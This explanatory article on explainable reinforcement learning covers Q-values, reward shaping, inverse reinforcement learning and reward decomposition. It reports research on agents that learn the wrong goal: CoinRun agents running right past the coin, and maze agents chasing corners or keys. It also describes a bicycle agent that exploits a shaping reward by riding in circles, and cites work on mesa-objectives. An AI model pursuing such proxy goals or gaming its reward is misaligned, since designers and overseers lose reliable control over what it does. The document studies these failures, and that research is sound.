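# Explainable reinforcement learning and what it reveals about an agent's objective

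## Rewards, policies and the objective an agent acts on

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that develops methods for explaining why a trained agent acts as it does. The agent learns by trial and error. It plays a game, flies a simulated drone or moves a robot arm, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually changes its behavior to raise that score. Training usually produces a neural network with a very large number of adjustable weights, and nobody can tell from the weights alone why the agent took a particular action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers on the problem. Some of the methods split the score into named parts, while others highlight the region of the screen that most affects the agent's choice, select a few informative clips of play, or replace the network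 with a small decision tree that imitates it.

People who look at such an explanation often also want to know what the agent is pursuing and what it will pursue when conditions change. It is much less clear that the methods can reveal this, partly because "the agent's objective" has at least three meanings that are easy to confuse.

### How an agent learns from reward

The standard model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that gives a number for taking an action in a state. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. At each step the agent observes the state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy, usually written $\pi$,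 is the rule it uses to choose actions.

Training pushes the agent toward a high total over time, which researchers call the return:

$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following its policy.

A delivery robot is at a junction. Reaching a charger one step to the left earns 2 points, and reaching a parcel three steps away, at the end of a corridor to the right, earns 10. All other steps earn nothing, the run ends at either place, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Turning left then has a Q-value of 2, and turning right has a Q-value of $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$, so a robot that picks the action with the higher Q-value goes for the parcel. If the discount factor is 0.4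 and the rewards stay the same, turning right has a Q-value of $0.16 \times 10 = 1.6$, and the same robot turns left.

The robot has to learn these numbers from experience. In Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, it works out a target after every step and moves its old estimate part of the way there:

$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,y$

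Here $y$ is the target, $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the state it has just reached, $b$ is any action available there, and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Suppose the robot values turning right at 5 and has learned that the best move from the first corridor square is worth 9. It turns right into that square and receives a reward of 0. The target is $0 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, and a learning rate of 0.5 moves the estimate halfway there, from 5 to 6.55. A deep Q-network does the same with a neural network instead of a table of numbers.

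Other agents use an actor-critic design, in which one part (the actor) holds the policy and another (the critic) estimates future reward. During training, when a move turns out better than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes that move more likely. After training, the actor picks actions without using the critic, so an engineer could delete the critic without changing a single move. This limits what the critic's estimates can explain. In a robot that simply takes the action with the highest Q-value, the figures 2 and 8.1 determine the turn, whereas in an actor-critic robot, the critic's figures only evaluate a decision the actor has made.

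### Three things called "the objective"

Most often, "objective" means the training reward, the signal the designer chose. Much of the field treats this as the agent's goal by definition. Saulières writes that the agent's goal is to maximize its cumulative reward, and Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe the reward function as the standard way of representing a goal in reinforcement learning. The training reward is easy to check, at least for the people who built the agent, because they can read the file that defines it.

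Even so, the file may not contain what the designer wanted. Abel and Ho point out that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because rewards matter only through how they rank policies, and doubling every reward does not change the ranking. They also restate a theorem, published in 2021 by Abel and other colleagues, that every finite environment of the kind described above has some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no ordinary reward function can express.

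Suppose a designer wants a robot to make the same choice at two successive junctions, both left or both right, and does not care which. The discounted reward is $a_L$ or $a_R$ at the first junction and $b_L$ or $b_R$ at the second, where the robot's state does not record its first choice. The acceptable policies have returns $a_L + b_L$ and $a_R + b_R$, and the unacceptable ones have returns $a_L + b_R$ and $a_R + b_L$. Each pair of returns has the same total, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones.

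A different gap arises during learning. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give a toy example of an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and earns 1 point for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so an observer with recordings of a thousand flawless runs could describe the agent's objective as "reach a door" or "reach something red", and either would fit every run.

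The second thing people call the objective is a goal that fits the behavior seen so far. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system appears to optimize its behavioral objective. More formally, they define it as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning methods work backward from observed choices to a reward function that would make those choices optimal. An observer needs little more than recordings of behavior to find a behavioral objective. This is also the notion's weakness, because arguably every system has one. A bottle cap's might be "1 if the cap does what it in fact does, 0 otherwise", which is true but uninformative.

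The operative objective is the outcome the agent's choices are directed at, including in situations it did not train on. An experimenter could test for it in the maze agent by building mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. If the agent reliably reaches the blue door from many starting points, its choices are directed at doors, at least when the alternative is red objects. An agent with an identical training record might instead reliably go to the red objects, in which case its choices are not directed at doors.

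The agent may instead have learned a set of turns keyed to particular wall patterns, in which case it wanders through the new mazes and ends up nowhere in particular. Such an agent has no operative objective, even though its training reward is as clear as before. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about learned systems in general, arguing that training optimizes all of them *for* something, but many may not optimize for anything themselves. They suggest that most organisms are like this too. Evolution selected plants for reproductive fitness, for example, and plants carry out the resulting heuristics without trying to achieve anything.

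The closest term in Hubinger and colleagues' paper is the mesa-objective, the criterion a trained network uses when it searches internally through possible outputs or plans. "Operative objective" is deliberately broader because it does not require a search. Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. They are firmer that, after training, the agent's actions no longer depend on the training reward. A designer who reads the reward function therefore learns only what shaped the network during training.

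### What would count as evidence

Psychologists faced this problem earlier in experiments where a rat learns the way to water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops running to the old spot after minimal further training, researchers take that as evidence that it represents a goal. If it keeps running there, they attribute the behavior to habit. Abel and Ho describe this procedure, reward devaluation, as a direct test of whether behavior is goal-directed.

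The test needs adapting for a trained network. Setting the reward for parcels to zero would not affect a delivery robot whose training is over, because the finished policy receives no reward signal. The experimenter has to change something the robot can perceive, such as the parcel's location.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn a related idea into a formal definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action also guaranteed the outcome. In their example, Bob burns down a garage to collect the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were guaranteed the insurance money without the fire, he would have no more reason to light it, so he intended the payout. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction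 was a side effect.

Ward and colleagues propose a behavioral test for machines whose beliefs nobody can inspect. They hold the outcome fixed in the environment and see whether the policy changes. They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which one agent was trained to fetch a coin but learned to run to the end of the level instead.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioral definition of intention agrees with the one based on the agent's own beliefs and utility if the agent would choose an optimal policy under every possible intervention and switches policy only for a strict gain. Real agents don't meet these conditions, so a test based on the behavioral definition can mislead in both directions. An agent may carry on as before because it failed to register the change, or it may change course for an unrelated reason. Ward and colleagues report a case of the latter. GPT-4, an OpenAI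 language model, translated a text containing instructions for an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Fixing the outcome changed the behavior, so a naive reading of the behavioral definition implies that the model had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions under which behavioral experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal: full observability, an agent that maximizes utility optimally, perfect generalization to new environments, and an observer free to design those environments. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. In a small simulated game, the observer can often redesign the environment, but the agent usually doesn't act optimally or generalize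 perfectly.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticize a measure that scores an agent by how well the hypothesis that it is optimizing a given utility function predicts its choices. If a mouse that may or may not want cheese is in a grid without any, every route is equally good, and aimless wandering looks the same as a search. Even when there is cheese, the mouse's goal could be this piece, any piece, or an end to hunger. Each answer adds or drops a condition, and the list of possible conditions has no natural end.

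They also don't think that looking inside the network avoids the difficulty, because a researcher who trains a classifier to detect goal-directedness in a network's internal activity must first decide which systems to use as examples. In their view, the measures show how well a formal model fits a system.

The point about granularity seems right, because no experiment can separate two goals that lead to the same action in every situation the experimenter can build. This is less of a problem for coarse contrasts. An experiment can show whether the maze agent heads for blue doors or for red objects, which is useful to know before putting the agent in a building with blue doors. A claim about an operative objective is therefore best read together with the alternatives the experimenter tested against it.

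### Kinds of explanation, and two questions

Researchers sort explanations by scope and by timing. A local explanation covers one decision in one state, such as that the robot turned right because right had a value of 8.1 and left had a value of 2. A global explanation describes the policy across many states, for example with a short list of rules for junctions, corridors and low batteries. Researchers compute a post hoc explanation after training, for an agent not built to supply one. An intrinsic explanation comes from the policy itself, which is readable because the designer made the agent learn a decision tree or a set of rules.

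None of these labels specifies which question an explanation answers. The Q-values of a single state may be enough to explain why an agent made a past decision, but what the agent is trying to achieve is partly a question about situations it has not yet faced. The robot whose Q-value for moving right is 8.1 might be trying to reach the parcel or the far end of the corridor, and the value is the same in both cases.

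A global explanation covers more of an agent's behavior than a local one, but it can still fail to identify the agent's objective. Even an exact record of what the maze agent does in every maze with red doors is not enough to tell whether it is seeking doors or red things.

Saulières sorts explainable reinforcement learning methods by what they explain, and finds that 176 works explain a policy, 90 explain a single action and 13 explain a sequence of interactions. The agent's goal is not one of the three targets. One plausible reason is that researchers often treat the training reward as the goal by definition, which leaves nothing to find out. User studies are also fairly rare, appearing in 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field.

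### DARPA's Explainable AI program

Researchers developed or tested several of the best-known methods in a program run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In its August 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA asked for systems that end users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". The two challenge areas were data analytics, where a system flags items for an intelligence analyst, and autonomy, where reinforcement learning produces decision policies for a simulated autonomous system such as a drone. The intended user for autonomy was a test operator who must decide how and when to use the system on future missions. DARPA noted that operating conditions often differ from the original design and that unanticipated missions will come up, so the operator has good reason to care what guides the system's choices.

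Work began in May 2017 with eleven development teams, six of which worked on autonomy, and a twelfth team for the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. According to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek, published in *Applied AI Letters* in 2021, the year the program ended, DARPA had planned to compare the systems on common test problems but chose a wider spread of problems instead. The psychology team was supposed to build a computational model of explanation, but this proved too hard, so it delivered descriptive models. About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, some 1,900 under a researcher's guidance and the other 10,800 on their own, for instance through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. These totals cover both challenge areas, so only part of them concerns reinforcement learning.

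In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha wrote that the program's evaluations would measure the quality of the explanations, users' satisfaction with them, users' understanding of the system, their performance on the task, and whether they trusted the system when it deserved trust and distrusted it when it did not. The planned experiments would compare users who received full explanations with users who received partial ones or none, and with users of a conventional system that could not produce explanations.

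*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides for prospective applicants, lists six questions that a user should be able to answer: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. Gunning's 2017 program update, under the same title, repeats them. None of the six covers the agent's objective, and DARPA did not ask for it in the technical part of the call either. According to Gunning and Aha, however, the team at the Palo Alto Research Center held that explanations should convey a system's goals, and the team at the University of California, Los Angeles, included "utility explanations" of why a system made certain decisions.

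The program's measure of understanding comes closest to testing whether a user knows the agent's objective. It includes the user's ability to predict what the system will do in new situations, which would be such a test if rival goals called for different actions in those situations. The definition does not require this, so a user could predict the maze agent perfectly in a hundred new mazes, all with red doors, without knowing what it was heading for.

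## Why behavior in the tested situations fits more than one objective

The difficulty with the red doors comes up in every inverse reinforcement learning problem. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterizes the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and the set is large. Because every policy is equally good when all rewards are zero, the set always includes the all-zero reward function, as Mario Martin notes in a lecture on the method.

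Ng and Russell dealt with this by having their algorithms search, among the rewards that fit, for one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This excludes the zero reward, but the rule is a heuristic, and the agent's behavior gives no evidence that the widest-margin reward is the right one.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an engineer who only wants to imitate an expert can use any reward that leads to good imitation. Someone who wants to understand the expert's motives needs the right reward, and so does someone who wants to know an agent's objective.

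### Rewards that differ only on paper

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, most clearly in reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. But careless shaping changes which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, whose agent was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, collecting the extra reward on part of every lap.

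Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$

At each step, the agent's reward includes the discounted potential of the state it enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. These terms cancel over a round trip, so the agent gains no reward from them by riding in circles.

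Suppose a corridor runs from square A to square B to a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, every other step gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. From B the agent can also step back to A. If B has a potential of 5 and A and the coin have a potential of 0, the shaped reward is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ for the step from A to B and $1 - 5 = -4$ for the step from B to the coin.

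| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q-value | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B to coin | 1 | −4 | 1 | −4 |
| B back to A | 0 | −5 | 0.81 | −4.19 |

The return from A is 0.9 both before the change ($0 + 0.9 \times 1$) and after it ($4.5 + 0.9 \times (-4)$). At B, both Q-values have dropped by 5, so taking the coin still beats turning back by 0.19, and the best policy is unchanged.

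This works for any potential. The optimal Q-value of an action equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Klassen subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of that equation and rearranges:

$Q(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_b \big(Q(s',b) - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$

This is the same equation for the shaped reward, with $Q - \Phi$ in place of $Q$. Shaping therefore lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount and does not change their order.

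The agent with shaped rewards behaves exactly like one that gets 1 for the coin and nothing else, even though someone who read those rewards as a list of its likes and dislikes would conclude that it loves square B and hates the coin. If the designer instead gave 4.5 for every step from A to B and no penalty for leaving B, shuttling back and forth forever would have a discounted return of $4.5 / (1 - 0.81)$, or about 23.7, while walking to the coin would have a return of only 5.4. The agent's best policy would then be to ignore the coin, as in the bicycle example.

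Ng and colleagues also proved that when the designer knows nothing more about the environment, only potential-based shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are sure to preserve the best policy. In a particular environment, many other changes may preserve it too.

### What better data would leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how far more or better data can narrow down an agent's possible objectives. For each kind of data, the paper assumes an unlimited supply and works out exactly which reward functions would still be impossible to tell apart.

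Even a complete optimal policy doesn't uniquely determine the reward, because different rewards can make the same actions best in every state. The delivery robot turns right, away from its 2-point charger, for a parcel worth 10 points, and it would do the same if the parcel were worth 2.5 or 1,000. Recordings of behavior reveal even less, because a good agent stays out of many states. They show little more about the rewards in those states than that they were not enough to draw the agent in.

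An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its objective if the observer knows the pattern of its mistakes. Such an agent is commonly modeled as Boltzmann-rational, meaning it picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where a larger $\beta$ means fewer errors. With $\beta = 0.5$ and Q-values of 8.1 for right and 2 for left, the robot turns right about 21 times for every left turn. If the parcel were worth 2.6 points, it would turn right only slightly more often than left. The frequency of left turns therefore shows how much better turning right is.

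Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of ambiguity remain even for such an agent. One is potential-based shaping, and the other arises when an action's outcome is random. Suppose a robot can cross a patch of ice or take a detour with a reward of 0. If it crosses, it is equally likely to land on a ledge or slide into a ditch, and the run ends either way. One reward function gives 1 for both outcomes, and another gives 10 for the ledge and −8 for the ditch. Crossing averages 1 under both, so all the robot's Q-values are the same and it crosses. If the ice then gets slicker and the robot always ends up in the ditch, crossing still gives 1 under the first reward function, but it gives −8 under the second, so the robot should take the detour.

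So two rewards that no amount of observation could distinguish in the first environment make opposite actions optimal in the second. Skalse and colleagues show more generally that a reward inferred from an agent's Q-values, or from anything computed from them, is essentially unconstrained in a new environment wherever the transition probabilities have changed. The theorem assumes that the reward can vary with the state the agent lands in. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, this second ambiguity disappears.

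They suggest watching the agent in several environments, which other researchers had already shown can reduce the ambiguity. An experimenter does roughly this by moving a door or a coin.

### Agents that may be bad at getting what they want

All these results assume that the agent either acts optimally for its objective or errs in a known pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

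Any reward function is then compatible with any policy $\pi$, because one possible planner ignores its input and always produces $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones like this. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that several absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. One combines the planner that ignores its input with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does, which is much like the bottle cap's objective.

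One awkward alternative to a sensible pair of planner $p$ and reward $R$ is $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that flips the sign of the reward and then applies $p$. Both pairs produce the same policy, and the second takes only a few more symbols to write down. An agent that walks to the door in every maze may want to reach doors and be good at it, or it may want to avoid doors and be consistently terrible at it. Both explanations fit its behavior so far, and both would fit its behavior in any further maze.

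The paper is about inferring human preferences, and part of its argument applies poorly to trained agents. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any description of a human's biases that people would accept is long, because it has to cover details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This seems much less plausible for a small maze agent, where "goes to the door by a short route" may be an almost complete description. The upside-down pair doesn't depend on this part of the argument.

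Still, this ambiguity does not prevent the observer from predicting the agent's behavior. The result assumes the observer already knows the entire policy, so more observation cannot help, and every compatible pair predicts the same moves. The pairs differ on what would count as success for the agent and what it would do if its planning improved. To choose between them, the observer has to assume something about the agent's competence that behavior alone cannot establish. For a trained network, knowing how it was made gives the observer good reason to make that assumption, because training strengthened whatever behavior collected reward.

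Less extreme errors in the assumed link between preferences and choices also matter, because standard methods use a very simple model of that link. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the agent's decision-making led to large errors in the inferred reward, while a more accurate model reduced them.

### CoinRun

In 2016, Amin and Singh distinguished two sources of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from changes to the reward, such as rescaling, that never alter what the agent should do. Experimental ambiguity arises when the observed behavior is optimal under two rewards, but different behavior would be optimal under each in other situations. For example, "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are experimentally ambiguous as long as the coin is at the end.

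Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with the game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10. The game generates new levels automatically, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers trained agents from the pixels on the screen with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place.

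The agents still dodged enemies and crossed obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The reward function was correct throughout and rewarded only getting the coin, so anyone who inferred the agents' goal from it would have been wrong.

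The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing it in more levels helped further. For comparison, they calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than that, so they may have been weakly drawn to it.

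Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same result. They also found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins placed anywhere in the level. Such limited variety isn't always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner when they moved the cheese. They then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around the corner during training, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

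An agent may also be able to resolve the ambiguity without any reward in the new situations. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that first trained with the coin at the right-hand end, then kept learning in the test levels. It received no reward information there but learned to go for the coin.

### The policy and the critic had learned different things

"Reach the end of the level" is ambiguous because, in training, the end was both the place farthest to the right and the place with a tall wall. When Langosco and colleagues separated the two, they found that the agent's policy was inconsistent with its critic.

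The critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. Whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference at any stage. Attribution maps, which highlight the parts of the image that affect the estimate, gave the end wall at least as much weight as the coin.

The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. If the policy had followed the critic's estimate, the agent would have stopped there or come back after passing through. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. They concluded that the critic had learned to value the wall, while the policy had learned to move right, which they called "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

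The critic and the policy did not have to match, because the critic influences the policy only during training, when "go to the wall" and "go right" always led to the same moves. Explaining an actor-critic agent by its value estimates can therefore mislead. An engineer who relied on them here would have predicted that the agent stops at the wall, which was wrong in all 114 cases.

### Wrong goals of other kinds

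Features other than position can also stand in for a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to reach yellow things or lines, and the training mazes fit both goals.

In the last game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which show the keys it already holds. The agent had learned to pursue keys for their own sake,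 although they were useful only for opening chests.

To distinguish agents that pursue the wrong goal from ones that have stopped working, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's recorded path through a small grid. Either the agent was heading for some square, or a fixed rule with no goal produced its moves. The probability that the paths were goal-directed was 99.99% both for a policy that kept going to the goal's old location and for one that found the goal wherever it was. It was about 7% for a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere. The method needs a list of candidate goals and a prior probability for each, which was easy here because any accessible square could be the goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the method soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

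### Why training lets a wrong goal survive

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of how this happens. It compares a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. Only training in the other levels, called distinguishing levels, can discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy.

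If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest. Its average return is therefore within 0.01 of the best possible. No real training process finds the exact optimum, and one that stops within 0.01 of it may produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists when distinguishing levels are rare enough. They don't show that training will find it, and the CoinRun agents that did well after training with 2% of coins out of place suggest that it often won't.

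The same arithmetic applies to testing. If 1% of levels distinguish the two goals and a tester draws 100 levels at random, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes none of the distinguishing levels.

The proposed solution is to have a second program choose the levels instead of drawing them at random. It picks the levels in which the agent falls furthest short of what an optimal policy would achieve, a shortfall called regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the program moves the cheese away from the corner until the mouse loses substantial reward by ignoring it. In theory, an agent that comes close to minimizing its worst-case regret must do nearly as well as possible on the true goal in every mixture of the available levels. In experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than random sampling but still produced some agents with the wrong goal. The approach also needs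 simulated levels that cover unusual cases and a reward signal that is correct in them.

### The preferences of 108 maze agents

CoinRun compares two goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tests what agents pursue across a much wider range of choices. The agents saw an 8-by-8 maze as an image and earned 1 point for reaching a goal object, with a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. The objects came in three colors (black, red and blue) and four shapes (crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then trained a copy of each agent further on each of the eight red or black objects, which added 96 agents for a total of 108.

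For the tests, the researchers added a color and two shapes that no agent had trained on, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any. Training had not prepared the agents to choose between two objects, so they could have behaved erratically.

Brown and Young checked whether each agent's choices were consistent by scoring the objects for that agent with the Elo method, which chess organizations use to rate players. Under this method, the chance that an agent picks one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, the agent should pick A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. An agent with circular preferences cannot fit this pattern. They fitted the scores on three quarters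 of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of those pairs.

This is good evidence that most of the choices followed a stable order, but it doesn't show that the agent has a goal. An agent that drifts toward whatever looks most like a cross would also score well. Reading the scores as values also assumes that the agent usually picks what it values more. If every score had the opposite sign and the agent preferred lower scores, the predictions would be identical, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies.

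Shape generally influenced these agents more than color did, with the cross the strongest feature and black the weakest. Langosco and colleagues' agent had favored color, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. It seems unsafe to assume which of the two a network of this general type will favor.

The agents' training history also affected how much they valued each feature. Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage of training, even when the second goal did not include them. A feature that both goals shared became more valuable, and the new feature beside it gained less value than it otherwise would have.

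Brown and Young built a simple model of these effects. Each feature has a value, an object's value is the sum over its features, and training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal object reaches a fixed level. To simplify, suppose that level is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red ring, that object starts at 2 because red already has that value, and training splits the remaining 2 equally between red and ring. Red ends at 3, ring at 1, and cross stays at 2. A red cross now has a value of 5 and a red ring only 4, so the agent would choose its old goal over the one it has just trained on.

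The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others and allows agents to partly confuse them. Its 57 parameters are shared across 298 agents, including some that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. When the researchers fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to account for only a small part of the variation. These results come from one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and the researchers trained each agent only once.

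The persistence of early goals is probably the most useful finding for explaining an agent. Even someone who perfectly understood the reward function from the last stage of training could not have predicted these agents' choices from it alone.

### What testing in new situations can settle

Testing an agent in a new situation can rule out an objective. Moving the coin ruled out "get the coin" as an explanation of what most of the CoinRun agents were doing, and making the wall permeable ruled out "get to the wall". This evidence is solid because the competing objectives would have led to different actions, and the agent reliably took one of them.

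Testing an agent rules out only the objectives that disagree with its behavior in the situations tried. The CoinRun policy may be trying to move right, or it may be trying to get as far as possible from where it started, which was always the left-hand edge. An experimenter could separate these by starting the agent at the right-hand end, but could then think of another pair of objectives that both fit all the results. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this experimental ambiguity disappears if the observer sees optimal behavior in a class of environments that covers every possible set of transition probabilities. No test program comes close to covering that range, and real agents don't behave optimally.

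No test can distinguish two rewards that differ only by scaling or shaping, but this ambiguity doesn't matter because the same behavior is optimal under both. Tests also can't rule out that an agent is systematically acting against its own objective. To judge that possibility, the observer has to rely on what is known about the agent's training.

The ambiguity that matters comes from features that nobody thought to vary, or that nobody can vary. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to label computer code. Even if all its training labels are correct, the agent may learn to give either the correct label or the label that a human engineer would give. Both goals are optimal in training, and they produce different labels only on adversarial code. Knowing the agent's beliefs about the world would help to predict its behavior there, but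 only if its goal were also known. An experimenter can distinguish the two goals by testing only with code that the engineer would label wrongly, and an experimenter who relies on the engineer's judgment cannot recognize such code.

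## Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition splits each Q-value into parts, one for every named component of the training reward. The delivery robot turns right because right has a Q-value of 8.1 and left has a Q-value of 2, but these totals don't show where the expected reward comes from. Decomposing them shows that the 8.1 comes from a parcel. Saulières found 10 works that explain an action by the agent's expected reward, and 8 of them use this method.

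Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) write in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that explanations of this kind give information "in terms of the agent's objectives". Whether the named parts of the reward reflect the agent's goals depends on where the names come from and how the agent learns the numbers for each part.

### From one Q-value to several

Many reward functions are already sums. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2, whose reward adds up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. An agent normally receives only the total. In reward decomposition, the designer passes it every term separately:

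$R(s,a) = \sum_{c} R_c(s,a)$

Here $c$ runs over the components. The agent then learns one Q-function per component, $Q_c(s,a)$, which counts only the rewards from component $c$. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the parts add up to the ordinary Q-value:

$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$

The agent still takes the action whose parts have the highest sum. To explain the choice, a program draws the parts as a bar chart, with a group of bars for each action.

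Suppose the delivery robot now uses 1 point of energy per step and nothing else changes. With the discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total for the three steps to the parcel is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$ points of energy.

| Component | Turn right | Turn left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel | 8.1 | 0 | +8.1 |
| Charger | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Energy | −2.71 | −1 | −1.71 |
| Total | 5.39 | 1 | +4.39 |

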